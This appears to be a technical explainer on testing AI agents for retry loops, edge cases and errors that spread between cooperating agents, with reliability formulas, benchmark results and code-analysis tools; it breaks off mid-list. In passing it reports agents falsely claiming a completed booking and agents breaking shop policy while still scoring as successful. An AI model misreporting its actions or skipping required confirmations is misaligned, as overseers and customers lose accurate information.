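# Testing AI agents for retry loops, unfamiliar inputs and errors that spread between agents

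## How AI agents work and how they are usually tested

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database search, receives the result and chooses again, until it produces a final answer or reaches a set limit. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and serve customers. In some systems, several agents work on the same task.

Because an agent takes many steps before anyone sees an answer, it can fail in ways that a model answering a single question cannot. It may repeat a failed action endlessly or mishandle a situation that neither its training nor its instructions covered. When agents work together, one agent's mistake may spread to others that build on it. Most agent tests reveal little about these failures because of how agents work and how testers score them.

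### One run from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up an online shop with a made-up database of customers and orders, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent therefore has to tell her how much each option would save (54.04 for the return, 41.64 for the exchange) and then book the return, because she prefers the larger saving.

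In a run that solves the task, the model might first receive the shop's policy, a list of tools and the customer's opening message. It has no direct access to the database, so it writes a tool call, which is a request for an outside function with the function's name and arguments. This function finds a customer by name and postcode. A program around the model executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and requests the order details. It then writes to the customer with both amounts. After she confirms, it calls the function that books the return, and when the result comes back, it sends her a closing message.

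Developers call the program around the model the harness. It runs the loop, executes the tool calls and enforces limits. Commercial toolkits follow the same pattern. Developer guides from the AI companies Anthropic (*Agent loop*) and OpenAI (*Running agents*) both describe a harness that calls the model, executes any tool calls in the output, feeds back the results and repeats until an output contains no more tool calls.

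Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the history so far, π is the model's choice of an action a given that history, and E is the environment, which returns an observation o. The sign ⊕ means that the harness appends the new action and observation to the history. These equations allow the agent to repeat its last action. After a failed call, the history contains the failure, and whether the agent tries something else depends on how the model responds to that text.

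A trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, results and outcome. It includes the outcome because an agent's closing message can be false. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that reports booking a flight, which should be verified by checking the database for a reservation. Anthropic also says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so the same model may score differently in another harness. In long runs, when the history nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the conversation.

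A model might never stop calling tools, so developers can set a stopping bound, which is a limit on turns, time, retries or cost that ends a run whatever the model outputs next. Yao and colleagues allowed 30 actions per task. In OpenAI's toolkit, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends with an error. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers limit turns and spending. If they set neither limit, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

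In Anthropic's toolkit, if a customer message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, that message starts a new turn with a fresh count, but the spending total carries over. The harness checks spending only after each response arrives, so a run can exceed its budget by the cost of that response plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

### Several agents on one task

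A multi-agent system has two or more agents that work on one task and pass messages or results to each other. Kim and colleagues do not count a model that reviews its own work, since everything still happens in one loop. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) treats such a system as a graph, with a point for every agent and an arrow wherever one agent reports to another. The pattern of arrows is the topology. The returns desk could take any of these forms:

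- In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. One looks up the order, another works out the refund and a third books it.
- In a parallel vote, several agents handle the same request without seeing each other's work, and a fixed rule picks the most common answer.
- In a hierarchy, an orchestrator agent divides the task among workers and assembles what they return.
- In a debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own.
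- In a mesh, every agent can send messages to every other.

Debate and mesh overlap, because "mesh" describes how agents are linked and "debate" describes what they do over those links. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes its debate as a two-round full mesh, in which each agent reads all the others' answers once before it commits to an answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring multi-agent patterns and finds that production systems typically combine two or three.

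A label such as "independent" does not fully describe how a system combines its agents' outputs. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, the agents that do not communicate settle on an answer by vote. Kim and colleagues' "independent" topology looks the same on a diagram, but the harness only joins the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote. A stray mistake that a majority would discard in the first system therefore goes straight into the second system's result.

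How agents are connected, or their topology, determines where an error can travel and what might stop it. A chain uses few resources but is prone to error propagation, according to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey. It also has no alternative route for a lost message. In an experiment from *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), one undelivered message cut later agents off from the evidence they needed in both a chain and a hierarchy, while a flatter layout preserved it through an extra direct link. A summarizing agent at the end can help. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), this agent compares the specialists' answers and resolves conflicts. Such checks require extra messages. Kim and colleagues put the overhead relative to a single agent at 58% for independent agents, 285% for a central orchestrator and 515% for an orchestrator whose workers also talk among themselves.

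### The usual test

Testers usually give an agent a fixed set of tasks and working tools, then report the share of tasks it completes. IBM's guide to agent testing treats this success rate as a fundamental metric. τ-bench, which has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, is a typical example. When a conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the required information, here the two amounts. The task scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent's steps do not affect the score, so it can look up the same order five times without penalty. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also score 1 after breaking policy, for example by booking a return before the customer confirmed it.

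In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an average over such scores cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. It also cannot distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. The measures they propose include ratios of success under disturbance to success without it.

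An older remedy is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues defined in the τ-bench paper as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a checker can pick out the good attempt. If a customer-service agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of handling eight identical requests without a mistake is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

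That calculation assumes the same 90% rate on every task. An agent that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model and the best in the τ-bench comparison of 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks. If its success rate had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%, so its failures must have clustered on particular tasks.

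To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and compute C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If nine of ten runs succeed, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain only successes, so the estimate is 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time. Estimates from a single task can be this far off, so testers average over many tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate to separate consistency from skill.

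pass^k still repeats the same task under the same conditions. In τ-bench the tools are deterministic, and only the wording of the agent's and the customer's messages varies between attempts. Eight attempts without an outage say nothing about an outage.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is a wrong outcome that the user experiences. Suppose the order database returns an outdated record, which is the fault. The agent's history now contains a false delivery date, which is the error. If the agent then refuses a refund that the customer is due, that is the failure. A vague instruction or a flaw in the model can also be a fault that starts this sequence.

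The sequence can also stop partway. A transient fault goes away if the agent repeats the call, and may leave no error, whereas a permanent fault remains however many times the agent retries. An agent that compares the delivery date with the shipping record may correct the error in time. A score based on the final outcome does not show whether faults occurred or how the agent recovered from them, so two agents with equal scores may differ greatly in how many faults they could tolerate.

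### Three failures that the usual test misses

In a retry loop, an agent repeats a failed action without changing anything that could make it succeed. For example, an agent might try to refund a card that is no longer in the customer's profile. The shop's tool returns "Error: payment not found", and the agent keeps sending the same call until it reaches a limit that ends the run. Repeating the call once would be reasonable after a timeout, so a test has to check whether the agent responds differently to a timeout than to this error.

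Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, define a stalled run more broadly, in a way that a program can check. The program adds up the remaining work (unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries) and raises an alarm if the total does not fall over a set number of steps while the run continues. They have not yet reported experiments, so the alarm's accuracy is unknown.

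A test of single answers can't reveal a retry loop because the agent acts only once. A standard test suite could in principle catch one, but its tools seldom fail unless the agent supplies a bad argument. An agent that loops until it reaches the 30-action limit scores zero, the same as one that issues a wrong refund. An agent that stops looping after twenty useless calls and then books the return still gets full marks.

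Unfamiliar situations come in two forms. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the inputs that developers used to train or tune the system. An edge case is a rare or extreme situation that the instructions do not clearly cover. Suppose a woman requests a refund for an order her late father placed, and wants it on her own card because the bank has closed his. The policy has no rule for this. A careful agent would transfer her to a human employee, using a tool that τ-bench provides. An agent that treats the request as an ordinary return might pay the wrong person.

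Test designers deliberately remove situations that the instructions leave open, which makes scoring more reliable. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allowed only one outcome, and they ran every shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguous ones. Anthropic likewise advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any task. Even on clear tasks, scoring can still be wrong when an agent finds an unexpected solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

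Agents may score well on the remaining tasks more through common sense than by following the policy. When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy from GPT-4o, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, which have odder rules. Asking a model a single direct question is also a limited test. It may well give a sensible answer about the late father's order, but that is weak evidence of what an agent will do when the fact comes up in the sixth message and the agent has a refund tool.

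An error cascade occurs when one agent's error spreads to other agents that rely on its output. Suppose three agents handle Mei Davis's return in sequence. The first reads the order and writes 540.40 instead of 54.04. The second confirms that the policy permits a return and forwards the amount. The third issues a refund of 540.40 and sends a confirmation. No program crashes and no warning appears, so this is also a silent failure, meaning a wrong result that reaches the user as if it were right. Paduraru and colleagues propose measuring this spread as the share of claims that are unsupported by the trace but still used in later steps.

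Separate tests of the three agents could easily miss the problem, since two of them did their narrow jobs correctly on the input they received. A test of the whole chain would show that the task failed but not where the error began. Much of the existing evidence on teams of agents also comes from unsuitable tasks. Kim and colleagues observe that researchers have evaluated multi-agent systems mostly on single-answer problems, where voting corrects mistakes. Five agents reach 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but when a chain of agents changes a database step by step, there is no vote to correct mistakes. Paduraru and colleagues write that AgentBench and GAIA, two benchmarks of general agent competence, were not designed to expose error cascades or loops in which agents keep delegating to each other.

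Several kinds of evidence are available about these failures. A mathematical model gives the rate at which retries or errors would multiply if its assumptions held. Analysis of program code can reveal a loop with no effective limit, but not how often users run into it. Testers can study cause and effect through controlled experiments, in which they inject a fault (cause it deliberately) and compare the result with a run of the same task without the fault. People who annotate traces can count which failures occurred in recorded runs and look for the agent and step where each began. Incidents, live trials and surveys help show whether these failures happen in actual use, and with what consequences.

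## Mathematical models of retries, long chains and spreading errors

If an agent's steps, retries and messages followed a few simple rules, testers could use arithmetic alone to predict how often it would fail. Real agents break these rules, but testers can still compare their measurements with the predictions. Some predictions, such as the number of calls that nested retries can produce, hold for any program.

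### How errors add up over a long task

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the chance of completing it is pⁿ. The probabilities multiply, as they do for repeated attempts at one task. At 99% per step, an agent would complete five steps 95% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that an agent completes with a chosen probability s:

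n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly, its chance of completing the whole task falls to one half at about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, that takes about 693 steps. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet one can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the feasible tasks considerably. The 99% agent can take only ten steps before its success rate drops below 90%.

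Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time. It measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it, and assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. The success rate then halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes.

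### When the agent can repair its mistakes

The formula pⁿ leaves no room for an agent that notices a wrong delivery date and looks it up again. To include repair, suppose that a correct state goes wrong with probability q at each step and a wrong state returns to correct with probability r. Write eₜ for the chance that the state is wrong after t steps. It is wrong one step later if it was right and went wrong, or if it was wrong and stayed wrong:

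eₜ₊₁ = (1 − eₜ)q + eₜ(1 − r)

The error rate stops changing when new errors balance repairs, which means (1 − e)q = er. Solving for e gives q/(q + r). An agent that starts in a correct state approaches this level as follows:

eₜ = q/(q + r) × [1 − (1 − q − r)ᵗ]

With q = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the limit is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. After ten steps, the state is wrong about 19% of the time with repair and 40% without it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After fifty steps, it is wrong about 20% of the time with repair and 92% without it.

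In this model, the error rate levels off only because the agent can undo every mistake. Once the shop has refunded 540.40 to Mei Davis instead of 54.04, an agent that notices the misplaced decimal point can't simply take the money back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state for such cases, which a wrong state enters with probability b per step and never leaves. In the paper's example, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, an agent that makes no repairs has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps. Raising r to 0.25 lifts that to about 60%. The values are invented, and the chance of avoiding permanent failure still drifts towards zero on a long enough run, but the example shows how much catching errors early can improve that chance.

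In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) measured real counterparts of q and r by scoring the same tasks before and after one extra model call and counting the changes in each direction. In one experiment, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

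Reitich shows that an extra call lowers the error rate only if that rate is already above q/(q + r), the same fraction as before. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.20 again, an extra call to check the answers reduces an error rate of 30% to 27.5% but raises one of 10% to 12.5%. Adding a reviewer to a team of agents that already works well can therefore raise its error rate.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same two rates, q and r. It treats them as constant across rounds of self-correction and reports evidence for this, so accuracy approaches a ceiling that further rounds can't raise. But the rates change when the input changes. In a programming test, Reitich gave a model 357 working programs to revise. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also contained a helper artifact from another model. A tester who measures q and r for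 one prompt therefore can't assume they will be the same for another.

### Why steps are not independent

Everything so far assumes that the chance of a new mistake stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

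To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. The exception was a group of Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. So q rises after a mistake for only some models, at least on a task this artificial.

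Records of actual agent runs show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that 90.5% of edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. A difficult file can cause repeated failures, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem in their rewritten histories by choosing the errors themselves.

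*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect of earlier errors on later steps as compound growth. If every earlier error adds a little to the next step's chance of failure, that chance at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the chance of failure at the first step and c is the strength of the effect. If q were 1% and c were 0.05, the chance of failure would reach about 2.5% by step 20. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit c to data.

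Designers can also make the assumption closer to true. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and the right move is known at every step. The paper estimates p by running its system on a random sample of steps with correct inputs, and finds that the error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. For most agents, a sample like this would give too optimistic a forecast, because the inputs never include the model's own earlier mistakes.

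A separate problem is that differences between tasks can make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works, even though the risk in each task stays the same. If half of an agent's tasks carry a 5% chance of failure per step and the other half 0.1%, the average chance at the first step is 2.55%. By step 100 nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average among surviving runs is about 0.13%.

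Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this possibility undermines the recent conclusion that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Several analyses, including one by Ord, who revised his earlier view, drew that conclusion from curves of success rate against task length, such as those published by METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with constant risk, could produce the same type of curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five leading models in METR's older data, they suggest that the risk does not decline within a task, while in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the times humans take to complete the tasks. Both results also rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, for instance that a long task behaves like a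 short one that continues.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and seldom recovered. A smooth curve such as pⁿ averages these two outcomes into a gradual decline that few individual runs would follow.

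### When to stop retrying

Suppose a tool call hits a transient fault, and each attempt succeeds with probability s regardless of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s = 0.5, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the fault is permanent, s is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

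The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Three attempts within the same second of a ten-minute outage are no more useful than one, which is a reason to wait longer before each retry. Retrying a whole task also helps less than the formula predicts, because failures cluster on particular tasks, as they did in τ-bench. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

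An agent often can't tell which kind of fault it has met, but every failure is evidence. Say that 20% of faults are permanent, and that an attempt succeeds half the time when the fault is transient. A permanent fault always produces three failures in a row, whereas a transient one does so with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fault is permanent after three failures is

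0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125) = 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 67%

The chance that another attempt will succeed is half of the remaining 33%, or about 17%. The same calculation works for any number of failures:

| Failures so far | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% |

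When the agent should stop retrying depends on the cost of each attempt. If a successful call is worth five times that cost, another attempt is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 20%, so the agent should stop after the third failure. Even with unlimited retries, it would succeed at most 80% of the time, because 20% of faults are permanent.

An error message can indicate a permanent fault sooner than timeouts can. Suppose "payment not found" is 20 times as likely to appear with a permanent fault as with a transient one. The odds of a permanent fault start at 1 to 4, and a single failure with this message multiplies them by 20, to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. The message is stronger evidence than two plain timeouts would be, and an agent that sends the same refund request again has ignored it.

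Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared plain retries with a harness that first classifies the failure. The harness retries after a timeout, but it repairs malformed arguments and fetches outdated documents again. They injected faults into 100 tasks and allowed one recovery attempt. The classifying harness succeeded 94.0% of the time and plain retries 85.3%. The gap was smaller in their main comparison, at 98.8% against 94.5%. Babu and Agrawal chose both the faults and the available repairs, so these figures may overstate the harness's advantage. Still, the wider gap with one recovery attempt fits the arithmetic, since choosing the right remedy matters most when few attempts are allowed.

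All of this assumes that repeating a call does no harm. If the shop's server books a refund but its confirmation gets lost, a retry could refund the customer twice. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request so the server can detect duplicates. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes each request anew. The retry's text may differ from the original's, and keys computed from the two texts may then not match.

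### Retries inside retries, and growing histories

Retries can multiply when several layers of a system retry independently. Suppose an agent tries a refund tool up to three times, each tool call tries a payment library up to three times, and each library call tries the bank's server up to three times. If the server is down, the agent's 3 tool calls lead to 9 library calls and 27 requests to the server. In general, *L* layers with up to *a* attempts each produce up to *a*ᴸ requests.

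The agent's trace may show only three failed calls, so testers have to count requests at the server to get the true number. The extra requests waste time and can prolong an outage caused by overload. Babu and Agrawal guard against such "retry storms" with a recovery budget that limits attempts, time, cost and depth. All the layers must share one budget to prevent retries from multiplying, because three layers with separate limits of three attempts can still send 27 requests.

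Retries by the agent itself have a further cost, because the harness usually sends the model the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds m tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second and nm on the nth. The total is

m(1 + 2 + … + n) = mn(n + 1)/2

The total number of tokens an agent processes grows with roughly the square of the number of turns, because the model rereads all earlier turns on each new one. At 1,000 tokens per turn, a successful five-turn run processes 15,000 tokens. A run that loops until it reaches τ-bench's limit of 30 actions processes 465,000, which is 31 times as many tokens for six times as many turns. Fixed instructions at the start add the same number of tokens on every turn, so their total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. A harness that replaces old messages with a summary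 avoids the quadratic growth.

Each retry by the agent adds another failure to the history that the model reads, while retries inside the tool or the payment library add nothing to it. Retrying at the lowest layer is therefore more efficient for clearly transient faults. The agent can better handle faults that need a different action.

### How an error spreads through a team

The simplest model of spread, like pⁿ, multiplies probabilities: the chance that an error reaches the end is the product of its chances of getting past each check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) applies this to a pipeline of four agents, where errors got past the three handovers with probabilities 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. The product is 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors survived. One plausible reason is that an error subtle enough to pass the first check is also harder for the next to catch. A single product also can't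 represent a team in which an agent receives messages from two others at once, or an agent that passes on only part of an error.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It measures how each agent responds to a changed input, then combines these responses along the workflow to predict the change in the final answer.

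To get these measurements, Yu and colleagues run a task twice, once as normal and once with an error planted in the input, keeping everything else the same. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent. It scores the change in the agent's input and the change in its output, each from 0 (no change) to 1, for four kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task. If an agent acts several times, as in a feedback loop, each turn counts as a separate point in the workflow, so the path of an error never returns to an earlier point.

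REPA then fits two maps for each agent v:

xᵥ(in) = Aᵥfᵥ

xᵥ(out) = Mᵥxᵥ(in)

Here fᵥ lists the changes that could reach the agent, both from the planted error and from other agents' messages. The input map Aᵥ describes how these combine into the change in what the agent reads. The response map Mᵥ describes what the agent does with that change. The agent dampens an error if Mᵥ is below 1 and amplifies it if Mᵥ is above 1. With four kinds of error, Mᵥ is a four-by-four table of numbers, which lets the model represent cases where a wrong fact in the input leads to invented content in the output. Yu and colleagues choose the non-negative values that best reproduce the measured changes, with a small penalty on large values.

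To make a prediction, REPA starts from the measured change z at the source and works through the agents in order, feeding each agent's predicted output change into the next agent's input map. In a chain, this amounts to multiplying the maps. In a branching workflow, REPA adds up the products over every path from the source to the final answer:

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

In this formula, B places the planted error at the agents that receive it, and M applies those agents' responses. Each W carries the change across one more link, through the next agent's input and response maps, and the longest path has L links. The term I covers the case with no further links. C picks out the final answer, and ŷ is the predicted change in that answer.

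The refund team is a small example with one kind of error and invented numbers. The first agent reads the order and reports to the other two. The second checks the policy and reports to the third, which books the refund. An error changes the first agent's input by 0.8.

1. The first agent's response is 0.75, so its output changes by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.
2. The second agent's input map halves what it hears, so its input changes by 0.30. Its response is 0.4, and its output changes by 0.12.
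3. The third agent's input map gives half weight to each colleague, so its input changes by 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. Its response is 0.5, and the final answer changes by 0.18.

Of the final change of 0.18, 0.15 comes through the direct link from the first agent to the third, and 0.03 comes through the policy check. Even a perfect policy checker would therefore reduce the change only to 0.15, while halving the first agent's response would reduce it to 0.09. A direct link can recover a lost message, as *When Messages Go Wrong* found, but it also lets an error bypass a check.

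Now suppose that all three agents read the faulty order record directly, and that this adds 0.40 to the input change of the second and third agents. The second agent's output then changes by (0.30 + 0.40) × 0.4 = 0.28. The third agent's input changes by 0.30 + 0.14 + 0.40 = 0.84, and the final answer changes by 0.42. The effect on the final answer has more than doubled, although each agent is no more sensitive to changes in its input than before.

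### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models, the largest of which has 122 billion parameters, and six workflows: a chain, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. For the main tests, they used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They fitted the maps on one set of questions and made predictions for another.

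REPA was good at ranking the test conditions from least to most affected. Its rank correlation with the measured order, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.84 over the three models. Direct regression, which fits a single map from the planted error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA did much less well at predicting the size of a change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

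The same weakness appears in a broader test, ErrPropBench-10, which Yu and colleagues built with 1,500 questions in ten settings, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the settings but fell to 0.50 in one. Its average error in predicting the size of the changes ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. On photosynthesis, for example, REPA ranked the conditions well (0.82) but misjudged the size of the changes by 0.39 on average. A tester could reasonably use REPA to decide which workflow to examine first, but not to forecast how many answers an error will spoil.

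Planting factual errors also made the final answers less accurate. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows for each model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The larger drop is weak evidence that errors spread between agents, because agents that all read the same false fact can fail together without misleading one another. The smaller drop is closer to the damage that one misinformed agent does to a team.

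Accuracy was already low before these losses. The smaller Qwen2.5 model, arranged as a mesh, answered only 38% of questions correctly before any error and 8% afterwards, a loss of nearly four in five correct answers. The same model in a feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%. Since an error can't spoil an answer that was already wrong, the same error might lower a more accurate team's score by more points, or by fewer if better agents are also better at rejecting it.

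Yu and colleagues also used the method to find and repair faults. After they disabled one agent, a version of REPA that works backwards identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a rule based only on each agent's own change. In a separate test, disabling agents cut accuracy from 32% to about 17%, and restoring the instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31%.

The main prediction results depend on scores from the observer, a DeepSeek model. Yu and colleagues checked the observer against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.87 for wrong facts and 0.60 for invented content, with weaker and less consistent results for the other two kinds of error. But they warn that this check does not validate the scores used for prediction, which they had collected earlier under a different procedure. In that procedure, the observer could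 see which error they had meant to plant and was told to disregard it. An observer that can see the intended error may report it consistently at every agent, which could make REPA's maps fit together better than they should. Direct regression might also have benefited from these scores, but it doesn't use the ones from the agents in between.

REPA's results so far come only from Qwen models in fixed question-answering workflows. Yu and colleagues leave it to future work to study teams that mix different models, use tools or change their own structure. The results therefore don't cover the refund desk, where an agent's mistake can change a database as well as a message.

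## Searching program code for loops without an effective limit

Testers can sometimes tell from an agent's code alone that it might run forever, because the code contains both the loop and any limit on it. In 2026, researchers searched for such loops in the code of thousands of projects and in users' bug reports.

### How a loop escapes its limit

Developers often build agents on a framework, a code library that supplies a ready-made harness. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 frameworks, chosen for variety, and records what ends the agent's loop in each. In 13 of them, the model's output ends the loop, for example by containing no tool call, calling a special "finish" tool or including an agreed phrase. A limit on turns or steps is only a backstop, and default limits vary widely. Vercel's toolkit stops after 20 steps, while the coding agent OpenHands allows 500.

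*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source project called LiteRAG, whose planner has no retry limit, timeout or budget. The planner asks a model for a plan and then parses the answer, converting it into a form that the program can use. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and asks again. If the plan parses but the program rejects it, the program sets a variable called "success" back to false and asks again. If a model put the same stray comma in every plan, parsing would fail each time, and the program would keep running at the owner's expense until someone noticed.

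Developers can also disable a limit or set it too high to matter. LangGraph, a framework in which an agent's program is a graph of steps, has a default limit of 25 steps (LangChain, *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*), which developers can raise with a single setting (LangChain, *GraphRecursionError*).

A limit in the wrong place is harder to spot. In another framework, Strands Agents, the reference page *strands.types.agent* describes limits that apply to one call to the agent, with counters that restart on the next call. Suppose a refund agent may take ten turns per call, and the surrounding program calls it again whenever a checker rejects the refund. Each call respects the ten-turn limit, but nothing limits the number of calls. LangGraph's limit has a similar gap because it counts steps of the graph, and a loop inside a single step doesn't add to the count.

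Two agents with separate limits can also keep each other going. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, analyze systems in which a failed check sends work back to an earlier agent and restores the attempts that agent had used up. If each agent has its own allowance of such repairs, two agents can return work to each other forever while both counters still show credit. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the process must end if the whole system shares one allowance of R repairs that never refills. The most attempts it can make is then

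(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where mᵢ is the number of attempts that agent i gets before any repair. With two agents, three attempts each and two repairs, the maximum is 3 × 6 = 18. Nested retries need a shared budget for much the same reason.

A program must also enforce the limits it declares. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six declared limits that nothing enforced.

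### How IAL-Scan works

Hou and colleagues use the term "infinite agentic loop" for a path along which a program can keep calling models, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, searches for these loops by static analysis, or examining code without running it. A plain text search for loops would flag many harmless ones and miss those that exist only in a framework's settings, such as two LangGraph steps that lead to each other.

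Their worked example comes from Bisheng, another open-source project. One of its functions calls a model that can request web searches. Whenever the model requests one, the function adds the request and a reply to the message history and calls the model again. IAL-Scan analyzes such a program in four steps:

1. It translates the code into a common representation. Frameworks have different names for the same operations, so IAL-Scan converts each program into standard facts about its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits. For Bisheng, these include a loop, a model call inside it, a message history that grows and an exit that depends on the model's output.
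2. It builds a graph from these facts. Arrows show which operation can lead to which, including links that the framework creates when the program runs, such as one agent handing over to another.
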